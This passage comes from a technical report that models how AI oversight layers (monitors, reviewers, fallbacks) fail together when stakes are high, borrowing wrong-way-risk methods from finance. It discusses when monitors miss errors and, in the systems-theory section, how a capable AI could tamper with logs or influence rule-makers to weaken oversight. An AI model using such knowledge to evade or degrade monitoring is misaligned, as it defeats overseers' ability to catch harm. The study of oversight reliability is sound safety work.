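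Critics have objected to both the conditions and the change of course. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" anyway, because it does not set a level of assurance. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

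Whether a pause by one developer reduces risk depends on what people use instead. Suppose a developer holds back a model that would add 10 units of risk, and a competitor's model is twice as risky for the same amount of use. The pause still reduces total risk if 30% of the use moves to the competitor, which adds 6 units, but increases it if 80% moves, which adds 16. Anthropic's argument could therefore be right for some releases and wrong for others. It is weaker for safeguards that barely delay a model, because a developer can keep those without falling behind its competitors.

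A system's safety case shouldn't use this argument to lower the system's estimated risk. A competitor's carelessness may be a reason to accept a higher risk, but it doesn't make the monitor catch more errors. The analyst should estimate the risk using the safeguards that would be in place after the commitment was loosened, and leave the comparison with competitors to a separate argument.

### When rising danger leads to tighter oversight

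Developers also sometimes add safeguards when they discover a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model from section 1 after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company added new tests and a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

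A stronger example followed in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at the lower "High" level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

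This was right-way risk, because a sign of greater danger made oversight more likely. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Within days, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the model's release, about a month after the pause. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

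These cases show that competition does not always loosen oversight. But they come from one company over a few months, and much of the monitoring began only after the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can also see pauses more easily than precautions that a company quietly drops, so public examples could give too favourable an impression.

The delay before oversight tightens can matter as much as the final level. Suppose a crisis lasts ten days, and a monitor covers 20% of actions for the first three days and 95% after the organisation raises coverage. Average coverage is 72.5%, but if 80% of the harm at stake arises in the first three days, coverage weighted by harm is only 35%. A written limit that tightens automatically could shorten the delay, but the analyst should still estimate presence separately before and after the change.

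### Entering the choices in the model

Each choice needs its own evidence about presence:

| Choice | When the layer is absent | Evidence for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Let actions through on a timeout | Each time a check gives no answer | Logs from the busiest periods and load tests |
| Override a check | For every action the override releases | Override logs and realistic drills |
| Test with safeguards off | Throughout the test | Test plans, compared with the settings testers actually used |
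| Monitor only some activity | For every run or action outside its scope | A full list of activity, compared with the monitor's logs |
| Loosen a commitment | After the competitor's release, for any safeguard dropped | Scenarios and judgement, since there are few past cases |

When a layer that fails closed times out, it stops the error but may cause harm through delay, and the analyst should record that harm separately. If an organisation reduces a layer instead of removing it, the layer's presence is between 0 and 1. For example, a monitor that checks a random tenth of actions has a presence of 0.1.

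If a company's commitment to keep its monitor depends on what competitors do, the analyst needs two probabilities to model it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a competitor releases a comparable system without safeguards, and a 50% chance that the company then drops its own monitor. The monitor would be absent in 15% of scenarios. If the harm at stake is three times as high in those scenarios as in the others, they account for about 35% of the total harm at stake. Both probabilities are guesses, so the analyst should also report the results if the monitor is present in every scenario and if it is present in none.

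One decision can also remove several layers at once. Suppose two monitors each check 60% of actions in a crisis and miss 10% of the errors in the actions they check, and their misses are independent when both are running. Both monitors miss about 21% of errors if unrelated decisions determine whether each is running, but about 41% if one manager always switches them off together. The analyst should enter that manager's decision once, as a common cause that disables every layer it affects.

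## Building a joint model of stakes and oversight failure

A joint model combines four estimates: how often a crisis occurs, how much harm is at stake in it, how often each oversight layer is running, and how much each layer misses when it runs. Figures for a single layer can make oversight look weaker or stronger than it is. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. Neither looks good enough alone, but together they would miss only 6% of hazards if their misses were independent. In a crisis, both detection rates could fall at once, and the 6% would no longer apply.

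### The procedure

The model takes five steps:

1. Define the states by observable signs, such as the length of the review queue, a declared emergency or a cloud provider's outage notice.
2. Estimate how often each state occurs and the harm at stake in it.
3. Estimate each layer's presence and miss rate in each state.
4. Combine the layers within each state to get its joint miss rate.
5. Multiply each state's harm at stake by its joint miss rate, then average over the states according to how common they are.

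In symbols, expected harm is

Σ p(s) × H(s) × F(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s, H(s) is the harm at stake and F(s) is the joint miss rate. If the layers are independent within the state, F(s) is the product of their overall miss rates, 1 − a(1 − m), from section 6.

The signs in step 1 must not include oversight failure itself. If an analyst defines a crisis as any day on which reviewers missed many errors, the stressed miss rate will be high by definition. The organisation should also already record these signs, because it will need them to sort past cases and test results into states.

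For step 2, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) suggests considering how much weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence, how severe the harm from a wrong decision could be, how probable that harm is, and whether someone would catch the error before it caused harm. The first three factors belong in the estimate of the harm at stake, and the fourth belongs in the miss rate. Also raising the harm at stake for errors that are hard to detect would count that difficulty twice.

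### Three layers in two states

In the example from section 1, the crisis state holds 1% of the time, and the harm at stake is 1 unit normally and 100 in a crisis. Suppose oversight consists of a monitor, a human reviewer and a fallback. All three are always present in the normal state. In a crisis, the monitor's checks time out, the reviewer can't reach every case and the fallback doesn't always start.

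| Layer | Normal miss rate | Presence in a crisis | Miss rate when present in a crisis | Overall miss rate in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 20% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Human reviewer | 25% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Fallback | 10% | 80% | 25% | 40% |

If the layers are independent within each state, the joint miss rate is 20% × 25% × 10%, or 0.5%, in the normal state and 62.5% × 80% × 40%, or 20%, in a crisis. Expected harm is therefore 0.99 × 1 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 100 × 0.2, or about 0.205.

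Averaged over time, the three layers miss 20.4%, 25.6% and 10.3% of errors. Multiplying these averages together with the average harm at stake (1.99) gives 0.0107, which is too low by a factor of about 19.

| Layers in place | True expected harm | Product of averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.823 | 0.406 | 2.0 |
| Monitor and reviewer | 0.550 | 0.104 | 5.3 |
| All three | 0.205 | 0.0107 | 19 |

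Each added layer reduces the harm but makes the shortcut less accurate. Every layer misses between three and four times as many errors in a crisis as on average, and these ratios multiply to about 37 for the three layers. Since a crisis accounts for half of the harm at stake, the shortcut underestimates the harm by a factor of about half of 37. An organisation with many layers therefore has more reason to model the crisis separately than one with a single layer.

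The example also suggests which estimates are most worth improving. Doubling all three normal miss rates would raise expected harm by only 17%, whereas raising the fallback's crisis miss rate from 40% to 50% would raise it by 24%. If crises took up 2% of the time instead of 1%, expected harm would nearly double. Keeping the monitor running throughout a crisis, without improving its accuracy, would cut expected harm to 0.085.

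### When layers are not independent within a state

Separating the states removes the dependence that comes from the difference between calm and crisis. Other dependence can remain inside each state.

One cause is shared absence. Suppose a crisis can bring network trouble, and that mild trouble stops only the reviewer, worse trouble also stops the monitor, and the worst stops the fallback as well. Each layer can still have the presence shown in the table, but their absences now overlap. The joint miss rate in a crisis is then about 29% instead of 20%, and expected harm is about 0.30. The analyst can either treat each level of network trouble as its own state or measure how often the layers are absent together.

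A state may also be too broad. Suppose that nine-tenths of crisis time is moderate, with 50 units of harm at stake and a joint miss rate of 15%, and that one-tenth is extreme, with 550 units at stake and a joint miss rate of 65%. The averages over the whole crisis are still 100 units and 20%, but true expected harm is 0.43, more than twice the 0.205 from the two-state table. This repeats the error from section 1 within the crisis state. An analyst should split a state if both the harm at stake and the miss rate vary a lot within it.

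Different types of error cause a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates three defences against malicious instructions, using assumed detection rates. The defences let through 6% of the instructions typed by a user and 42% of those hidden in a document that the AI system retrieves, because the filter on user input doesn't check the document. The book also warns that filters that can't process a language, such as Telugu written in Latin letters, will all miss attacks in it. Giving each important type of error its own row deals with both cases.

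An organisation that can test the layers in order does not need to assume that they fail independently. It can test each later layer on just the errors that all earlier layers missed. Multiplying the first layer's miss rate by these conditional miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate for the tested conditions, even if the layers' failures are related. However, few errors reach the last layer. If 50% of 80 planted errors get past both the monitor and the reviewer in a crisis exercise, the organisation has only 40 left to test the fallback.

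### Separating failure, propagation and harm

It often helps to split the harm at stake back into the chance of an AI error and the damage the error would do. Srivastava and Sah's formula from section 1 has three factors: technical risk (the AI fails), deployment risk (the failure leads to harm) and consequence risk (the severity of that harm). Different teams usually control technical risk and deployment risk, so separating them helps an organisation decide whether to improve the AI system or the oversight.

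They also prove that the middle factor equals the chance that someone or something carries out a failed output, provided that harm happens whenever one is carried out and never otherwise. An organisation can therefore test this probability, for instance by timing its emergency stop. They score automation by who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect failures, and use the highest of the three scores because one weak point may be enough to allow harm.

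The three-layer example fits this division if each factor can vary by state. The figures below are per decision.

| | Normal | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI failure | 1% | 10% |
| Share of failures that get past all layers | 0.5% | 20% |
| Severity of a failure that gets through | 100 units | 1,000 units |

Expected harm is again 0.205. The average severity of all failures is 183 units, but the failures that get through average 821, because most of them happen in a crisis. Using 183 instead would give an expected harm of 0.046, less than a quarter of the true figure, even with the correct overall failure and propagation rates.

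Srivastava and Sah's case study of Knight Capital shows the danger of fitting such a model to one disaster. They treat the firm's $440 million loss as the expected loss and infer that each software release had a 98% chance of failing. But a single loss doesn't establish the average, and a release process that fails one time in ten could have produced the same event. The savings they calculate from better testing depend on the 98% estimate.

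They also note that when an AI agent takes many actions, failures may compound before anyone detects them, which raises both the severity and the chance of harm. Slow detection then affects two of the three factors, so an analyst cannot estimate them separately.

### Three ways to model the dependence

A table by state is the simplest model and usually the best to start with. A reviewer can check every number in it, and each number can come from a different kind of evidence, such as logs, planted errors or drills. The table works well when conditions change abruptly, such as when a network goes down, but less well when stakes rise gradually, because the result then depends on where the analyst draws the line between states.

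For gradual changes, the analyst can let the miss rate rise smoothly with the harm at stake. Hull and White did this for default rates (section 2), but their exponential formula could give a miss rate above 100%. A version based on odds avoids that:

odds of a miss = e^a × H^b

As in their model, b sets the strength of the dependence, and the analyst refits a so that the average miss rate matches the measured one.

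Suppose the harm at stake is 1 unit in 90% of cases, 10 units in 9%, 100 units in 0.9% and 1,000 units in 0.1%, for an average of 3.7 units. Suppose also that the measured average miss rate is 5%.

| Increase in the odds of a miss for each tenfold rise in stakes | Miss rate at 1 unit | Miss rate at 1,000 units | Expected harm | Dependence multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5% | 0.185 | 1.0 |
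| Doubles | 4.5% | 27% | 0.535 | 2.9 |
| Triples | 4.1% | 53% | 0.923 | 5.0 |
| Fivefold | 3.5% | 82% | 1.41 | 7.6 |

The average miss rate is 5% in every row, so the whole difference comes from when the misses happen.

The main risk is extrapolation. In the invented test results at the end of section 4, two monitors jointly missed 3% of minor errors, 9% of severe errors, and 15% of extreme errors. Severe errors did ten times the damage of minor ones, and extreme errors did 1,000 times the damage of minor ones. Fitting a curve to only the first two groups would give a predicted joint miss rate of about 50% for the extreme group, which is far too high. For another system, the same method could give a prediction that is too low, so the analyst needs at least some tests at the highest stakes.

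The third choice is the one-factor model from section 2. It takes an average miss rate and a correlation, ρ, and gives the miss rate in a state of any severity. For an average miss rate of 5%, it gives the following results.

| ρ | Middling state | 1-in-100 state | 1-in-1,000 state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 17% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 50% | 78% |

If ρ = 0.3 and two such layers miss errors independently within each state, 27% of errors in the 1-in-1,000 state would get past both. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates would give only 0.25%.

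The 33% miss rate applies at the threshold of the worst 1% of states, so it is the lowest rate within that group. The average over the whole group is about 41%. If the harm at stake is 100 units in those states and 1 unit in the rest, expected harm is about 0.46 units and the dependence multiplier is 4.6. Using 33% for the whole group would understate both.

The input must also be an average over good and bad conditions. A team that tests in ordinary conditions might measure a rate of 2.5%, which is the median when ρ = 0.3. If the team enters that figure as the average, the model gives 37% for the 1-in-1,000 state instead of 52%.

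The one-factor model suits many similar cases that all depend on one condition, such as thousands of reviews that slow down together when the workload rises. The Basel Committee explains that the model relies on having many small exposures, so that their individual risks cancel out and only the shared factor matters. The model therefore doesn't suit a system of three very different oversight layers.

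ρ has no established value for oversight. Even in banking, regulators set it partly by judgement. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, for example, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for regulated financial institutions with assets of at least $100 billion and for unregulated ones of any size. Applying the same multiplier to a set of closely connected monitors would raise ρ from 0.3 to 0.375, and the two stressed miss rates from 33% to 39% and from 52% to 62%.

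| Model | When it suits | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table by state | A few distinct conditions | Separate estimates for each state | Hides variation within a state |
| Smooth miss rate | Stakes that rise gradually | Tests at several levels of stakes | Extrapolates beyond the tests |
| One-factor model | Many similar cases and one shared condition | An average miss rate and a correlation | The correlation is mostly judgement |

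An analyst who has the data for two of these models can easily run both as a check. If the results differ greatly, the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

### Tail dependence

All three models require a decision about the most extreme conditions, where there is least data. Two quantities have tail dependence if the chance that one is extreme, given that the other is, doesn't fall to zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. Their correlation doesn't tell us whether they have it. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) point out in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* that correlation is a natural measure for risks with normal or some closely related distributions, and that people go wrong when they assume its properties hold for other risks.

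Suppose an analyst tracks the harm at stake and the strain on oversight each day. A Gaussian model links the two as if they were correlated normal variables. An alternative links them through a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more common. Both models have a correlation parameter of 0.5. The table shows how likely it is that one of the highest-stakes days is also one of the worst days for oversight.

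| Level | Gaussian | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of days for both | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit at ever more extreme levels | 0% | 25% |

The Gaussian model treats the very worst days for stakes and for oversight as almost unrelated. It predicts a day on which both are in their worst 0.1% about once in 50 years, while the t model predicts one about once in ten years. The models would be hard to distinguish using ordinary records. Over 1,000 days, the Gaussian model would predict about 12 days on which both were in their worst 5%, and the t model about 17.

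Evidence from finance and insurance is mixed. *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas* (2010), published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, tested copulas, which are functions that describe how variables depend on one another separately from how each behaves alone, and found that the more conservative models often fitted real data best. But Poon found strong evidence that daily stock market returns do not have tail dependence, so models that assume it would overestimate the risk of simultaneous extremes. Most of the joint extremes came from changes in volatility, since large movements are more common in all markets during turbulent periods.

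Poon's explanation supports using a table by state. If a shared condition causes most joint extremes, an analyst who defines that condition well and estimates miss rates within it captures most of the dependence. The Gaussian model is more dangerous when the analyst has no sign of such a condition and uses one correlation for both calm and crisis.

Small correlations between individual losses can also make their totals much more correlated, and can sometimes amplify tail dependence, as Cooke, Kousky and Joe show. If every pair of cases has a correlation of 0.01, the totals for two groups of 100 cases have a correlation of 0.50, and for two groups of 1,000 it is 0.91. These correlations don't change expected harm, but they make a very bad year more likely, and a test on individual cases would probably not detect them.

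### Errors that trigger further errors

The models so far treat each error as a separate event. But an AI agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may then mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, call this "turbulent AI risk". They model it with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

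rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate without any earlier incidents, tᵢ is the time of an earlier incident, and φ is the extra rate it causes, which fades with time. Their version has two types of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can trigger the other.

They tested whether earlier errors help predict later ones, using records of coding agents from five software projects. In 78 sessions set aside for testing, which contained 52 errors, the Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better than a model that ignored earlier errors. The gain was equivalent to making each error about 21% more likely under the model, and the 90% interval for the total gain excluded zero. The Hawkes model also predicted better on a second dataset of 950 agent runs with 270 failed decisions.

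The evidence for triggering is weaker than the evidence for clustering. Only eight of the 78 sessions had more than one error, and on an earlier, smaller test set, the 95% interval for the gain in timing included zero. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are harder throughout, even if no error causes another. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and do not claim to have measured how supervision affects triggering. They also cite a study in which false statements weakened as they passed between AI agents.

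If triggering does occur, the joint miss rate matters twice: oversight has to stop the first error, and then the errors that follow from those it missed. Suppose each missed error leads to r further errors, which do the same damage and face the same joint miss rate F. One missed error then leads to rF further missed errors, each of which leads to rF more. The total, including the first, is

1 / (1 − rF)

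provided that rF is below 1. The table applies this to the three-layer example.

| Further errors per missed error (r) | Expected harm with monitor and reviewer | Expected harm with all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.255 |
| 2 | No limit | 0.338 |
| 4 | No limit | 1.01 |

Without the fallback, oversight misses half of all errors in a crisis. If each missed error causes two more, oversight misses one of those on average, so the expected total keeps growing until the crisis ends or someone stops the system. The fallback reduces the joint miss rate to 20%, which is enough to make the chain of errors die out. In the normal state, these follow-on errors add about 1% to the harm, so tests in calm conditions would hardly detect the effect.

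Triggering therefore adds to wrong-way risk, but how much it adds depends heavily on r. The settings in Yan and colleagues' simulation imply that each unchecked incident causes about 0.5 further incidents over a long period. That would double the number of incidents if nobody intervened, but with all three layers in place it would raise expected harm only from 0.205 to 0.227.

In the simulation, a learned policy decides when a human should take over from the AI and how much to check. In runs that began under AI control, humans were in charge 0.9% of the time with triggering at half its baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Average incidents per run fell slightly across that range, from 5.6 to 5.1, because people took over more often. A low incident count can therefore reflect intensive supervision of a dangerous system, so an organisation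 that cut supervision because incidents were rare could be making a serious mistake.

Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its baseline had the opposite effect. It cut the share of time under human control from 76.0% to 13.7% and raised the chance of at least three incidents in a short period from 36.7% to 57.4%. If a crisis makes skilled people scarce, a policy that balances costs this way could reduce supervision when triggering is most dangerous.

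These percentages describe a simulation, so they aren't estimates for any real system. The model assumes that supervisors learn of incidents promptly, and it holds incident severity fixed. An analyst who adopts it would need to add detection delays and let severity differ between normal conditions and a crisis.

### The systems-theory objection

Many safety engineers would object to the whole approach. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, treats safety as a property of a system of people, organisations and technology. On this view, accidents come from interactions between parts that may each be working as intended, so a list of layers and probabilities cannot capture them.

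The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with Leveson's book, applies this view to loss of control over AI. It argues that disasters never have a single root cause, and recommends asking whether everyone responsible for safety, from the operator to the regulator, can observe what is happening, understand it, decide well and act. A capable AI system can interfere with any of these steps, for example by tampering with logs or influencing the people who make the rules. Each success weakens oversight and makes the next one easier. A table that treats miss rates as fixed leaves out this feedback.

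*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends stronger authorisation with fewer shared failure modes as the possible consequences grow, while allowing for the harm that delay could cause. It cites Leveson on the shared weaknesses of protective measures.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) classified public failures of AI agents by the kinds of control involved. Among incidents that better control of the agent itself could have interrupted, 68% also involved a failure of supervision and 83% a failure in engineering operations. These percentages are consistent with the objection but don't establish that the failures interacted, because an incident usually becomes public only after it has got past every layer. Every such incident would show several failures even if the layers had failed independently.

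The Deepwater Horizon (section 5) is a clearer example, because even accurate failure rates for each of its two sealing devices would not have shown that using the first could disable the second.

The objection is correct about what the model leaves out, but the model is only meant to correct the multiplication implicit in arguments from several imperfect layers (section 1), so that the result accounts for the conditions in which most of the harm could occur. Hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm, still has to come first because it determines which states, layers and connections belong in the table.

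*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes external reviewers' criticisms of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers objected that the case relied on tests of the model without enough assurance about the processes and organisation around it. A joint model built only from test results would have the same gap. The reviewers also found that the case did not specify what its human oversight would consist of in practice. An analyst has to specify this before estimating a human overseer's presence or miss rate.

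Once hazard analysis has found an interaction, the analyst can often include it in the model. For example, if stopping the AI system halfway through a task can disable the fallback, the analyst can estimate the fallback's miss rate separately for cases with and without such a stop. Interactions that nobody has found are harder to include, but the analyst can assume that some share of the harm in a crisis bypasses every layer. If that share is 10%, the joint miss rate in the three-layer example rises from 20% to 28% and expected harm from 0.205 to 0.285. The 10% would be a guess, but it limits how much protection the organisation can claim, because a tenth of the harm at stake in a crisis would get through even if all three layers worked perfectly.

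## Bounding the risk and stress testing when data are missing

The joint model needs a miss rate for the crisis state, which is usually the number an organisation knows least about. An analyst without a good estimate can still work out how large the risk could be, and can collect some of the missing evidence by creating crisis conditions on purpose.

### What a few crisis cases can show

If 1% of errors occur in the crisis state, a random sample of 1,000 errors contains only about ten from a crisis. Catching all ten would not be enough to show that oversight works well in a crisis, because a layer that misses a quarter of crisis errors still has a 6% chance of catching ten in a row.

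If oversight catches all of n independent errors, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that miss rate, the chance of n catches in a row would be 5%. Srivastava uses the same formula to set the size of tests.

| Errors tested, all caught | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided, so 299 cases without a miss are enough to bound the miss rate at 1%, compared with about 370 under the two-sided intervals of section 4. In the two-state example from section 1, with a miss rate of 5% in the normal state, the upper limit on expected harm is 0.31 after ten crisis cases without a miss and 0.14 after thirty.

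Random sampling is an inefficient way to find crisis errors, since a team would need to sample about 30,000 errors to get 299 from crises. Checking ordinary cases is even less efficient because most contain no error. If 5% of crisis cases contain an error, a sample of ten crisis cases has a 60% chance of containing none.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but 30 errors planted on the same afternoon are not. Suppose one crisis in five disables oversight completely. A drill that imitates one typical crisis has an 80% chance of missing this, however many errors the testers plant. Thirty drills, each imitating a different crisis, have only a 0.1% chance of all missing it. An organisation should therefore spread its planted errors over as many kinds of crisis as it can.

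### The range that the averages allow

An analyst who knows the average miss rate and how the harm at stake varies can bound the dependence multiplier, even without knowing whether the misses happen when the stakes are high.

In the two-state example, the average miss rate is 5.45% and the crisis state holds 1% of the time. In the worst case, as many misses as possible occur in the crisis state, where the harm is greatest. A crisis miss rate of 100% contributes 1 percentage point to the average. The other 4.45 points come from the normal state, so its miss rate is about 4.5%. Expected harm is 0.01 × 100 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.045, or about 1.04.

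In the best case, oversight misses no errors in a crisis and 5.5% of errors at other times, so expected harm is 0.0545. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average harm gives 0.108. The dependence multiplier, which is the ratio of expected harm to this product, must lie between 0.5 in the best case and 9.6 in the worst.

The same method works with any number of states. The analyst ranks situations by harm at stake and assigns a miss rate of 100% from the top down until the average is used up. If f is the average miss rate, the highest possible expected harm is

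f × (average harm at stake in the worst f of situations)

*Option-Based Pricing of Wrong Way Risk for CVA* (Kenyon and Green, 2016) proves the equivalent result for banks: in the worst case, every default occurs on the simulated paths with the greatest exposure.

One example in section 7 had four levels of harm at stake: 1 unit in 90% of cases, 10 units in 9%, 100 units in 0.9% and 1,000 units in 0.1%. If the average miss rate is 5%, expected harm is highest when oversight misses every case at 1,000 and 100 units and four-ninths of those at 10 units. Expected harm is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.4, or 2.3 units, compared with 0.185 from multiplying the average miss rate by the average harm at stake. The ratio between the two can therefore be as high as 12, while the steepest curve in section 7 gave 7.6.

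A better average miss rate doesn't necessarily improve the worst case. The table shows this for the two-state example.

| Average miss rate | Product of averages | Worst-case expected harm | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.45% | 0.108 | 1.04 | 9.6 |
| 2% | 0.040 | 1.01 | 25 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.10 | 50 |

Cutting the average miss rate from 5.45% to 1% reduces the product by more than 80% but the worst case by only 4%, because oversight with a 1% average can still miss everything in every crisis. The worst case improves substantially only once the average falls below the share of time spent in crisis.

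### The worst case for a bank's portfolio

Ranking is enough to bound the expected harm from one layer. To bound extreme losses, an analyst can use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Memartoluie, Saunders and Wirjanto (2014), in *Wrong-Way Bounds in Counterparty Credit Risk Management*, applied it to a large financial institution's derivatives with about 4,800 counterparties. They modelled the largest 220 counterparties, which accounted for more than 95% of the exposure, and the largest 410, which accounted for more than 99%.

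The inputs were up to 2,000 market scenarios, which determined how much each counterparty would owe, and up to 5,000 states of a shared credit factor, which determined how likely the counterparties were to default. The probability of each scenario and each credit state was known, but not how likely they were to occur together. An optimization program found the joint probabilities that maximized the average loss in the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes.

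Memartoluie and colleagues compared this worst case with a conventional Gaussian model, in which the analyst assumes a correlation between total exposure and the credit factor. The Gaussian model gave about 44% to 98% of the worst-case figure, depending mainly on the assumed correlation. With 220 counterparties and full correlation, it came within about 5% of the worst case.

For this portfolio, the choice of correlation therefore changed the answer by a factor of about two. That range is much narrower than 0.5 to 9.6, partly because the measure already covers only bad outcomes. Memartoluie and colleagues also assumed that each counterparty's own luck was unrelated to the markets, so their worst case leaves out wrong-way risk specific to one counterparty and could be too low.

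### Narrowing the range

A miss rate of 100% in every crisis is often implausible. Kenyon and Green make the same objection to credit models in which the simple worst case makes default certain on the paths with the highest exposure. They instead limit how much the default probability can vary, for example to the variation seen in a stressed period. The worst case then pairs exposures with default probabilities in rank order, highest with highest.

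An organisation could do this with records of how its miss rate varies from day to day. Suppose it misses 3.5% of planted errors on 90% of days, 20% on 9% of days and 50% on 1% of days, which averages 5.45%. If nobody recorded the stakes on those days, the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.8, if the crisis fell on 3.5% days, to 5.1, if it fell on the 50% days. These limits are valid only if the records include some crisis days, since a miss rate that never exceeded 50% in calm months could still reach 100% in a crisis.

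Glasserman and Yang (2015), in *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk*, call the worst case useful as a bound but unlikely in practice. Their method adds a penalty for departing from a baseline such as independence. Reducing the penalty moves the result from near the baseline towards the worst case. With two states, the method amounts to choosing how many times higher the odds of a miss are in a crisis than in normal conditions. The average miss rate is 5.45% throughout the table.

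| Odds of a miss in a crisis, compared with normal | Crisis miss rate | Dependence multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.45% | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 10% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 22% | 2.5 |
| 19 times | 50% | 5.1 |
| 50 times | 72% | 7.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 9.6 |

For scale, the SPAR-H multipliers in section 3 multiply the odds by 50 when extreme stress is combined with barely adequate time. An analyst who can't justify choosing any one row can report the highest row where the system still meets its safety target. Reviewers can then judge whether a worse crisis is plausible.

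A low measured correlation is not a good reason to dismiss the bottom rows. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation Under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) proves that losses with even a tiny positive dependence can look independent up to some threshold and be perfectly correlated beyond it. In the paper's example, 1,000 borrowers each have a 1% probability of default, and the correlation between them is below 0.1. The loss a bank should expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years can then be 50 times what it appears to be before such an event has happened.

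This is possible if the borrowers default independently in 999 years out of 1,000 and all default in the remaining year. The correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is then just under 0.1. In most years about nine default, and rarely more than 20. Oversight layers that all depend on one rarely used emergency system could behave the same way.

### Bounds for several layers

If any one of several layers can stop an error, their joint miss rate can't be higher than the lowest individual miss rate. In the three-layer example of section 7, the monitor, reviewer and fallback miss 62.5%, 80% and 40% of errors in a crisis. Their joint miss rate is then 20% if they are independent and at most 40% if they are not. With the same bound in the normal state, total expected harm could reach 0.50, compared with 0.205 if the layers are independent within each state. An analyst who knew only each layer's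 average miss rate over time would have to allow for expected harm of up to 1.09, about 100 times the estimate from multiplying the averages.

Measured correlations can replace the extremes. For two layers with miss rates p and q, *SAGE* (2026) gives the joint miss rate as

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both layers miss 50% of errors in a crisis, the joint miss rate is 25% when ρ is 0 and 32.5% when ρ is 0.3. The value of ρ should come from tests under crisis conditions.

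If every layer has to work, the worst case is reversed, because the system fails more often when the layers fail at different times than when they fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safe AI agent needs three separately certified layers. One checks the agent's plan against the user's intentions and rules, another checks that the agent is approved to act in the current conditions, and the last controls how it carries out the plan. In the paper's example, a care-home robot is safe only when all three layers succeed, and they individually succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time.

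From those averages alone, the chance that the robot is safe is at least 77%. It is lowest when the layers never fail on the same occasion, because every failure then spoils a different task. The chance rises to 78.7% if the layers fail independently and to 90% if their failures overlap as much as possible, because shared failures spoil fewer tasks.

If the same three layers were backups for one another, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.04% under independence and up to 5% in the worst case, 125 times as high. Assuming independence therefore causes only a small error when all the layers must work, but it can cause a very large one when they are backups. An analyst has to establish which arrangement a system has before choosing a bound.

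Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter figure of 83.0%, which accounts for how often each pair of layers fails together. Their exact figure under the same assumptions is 82.6%, so 83.0% is not the lower bound they present it as. It is too high because the formula counts an occasion as safe when all three layers fail.

### When the worst case is close to the truth

Layers that share a model can come close to the bound. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When the agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If the copies failed equally often, their joint failure rate was about 95% of the highest possible value.

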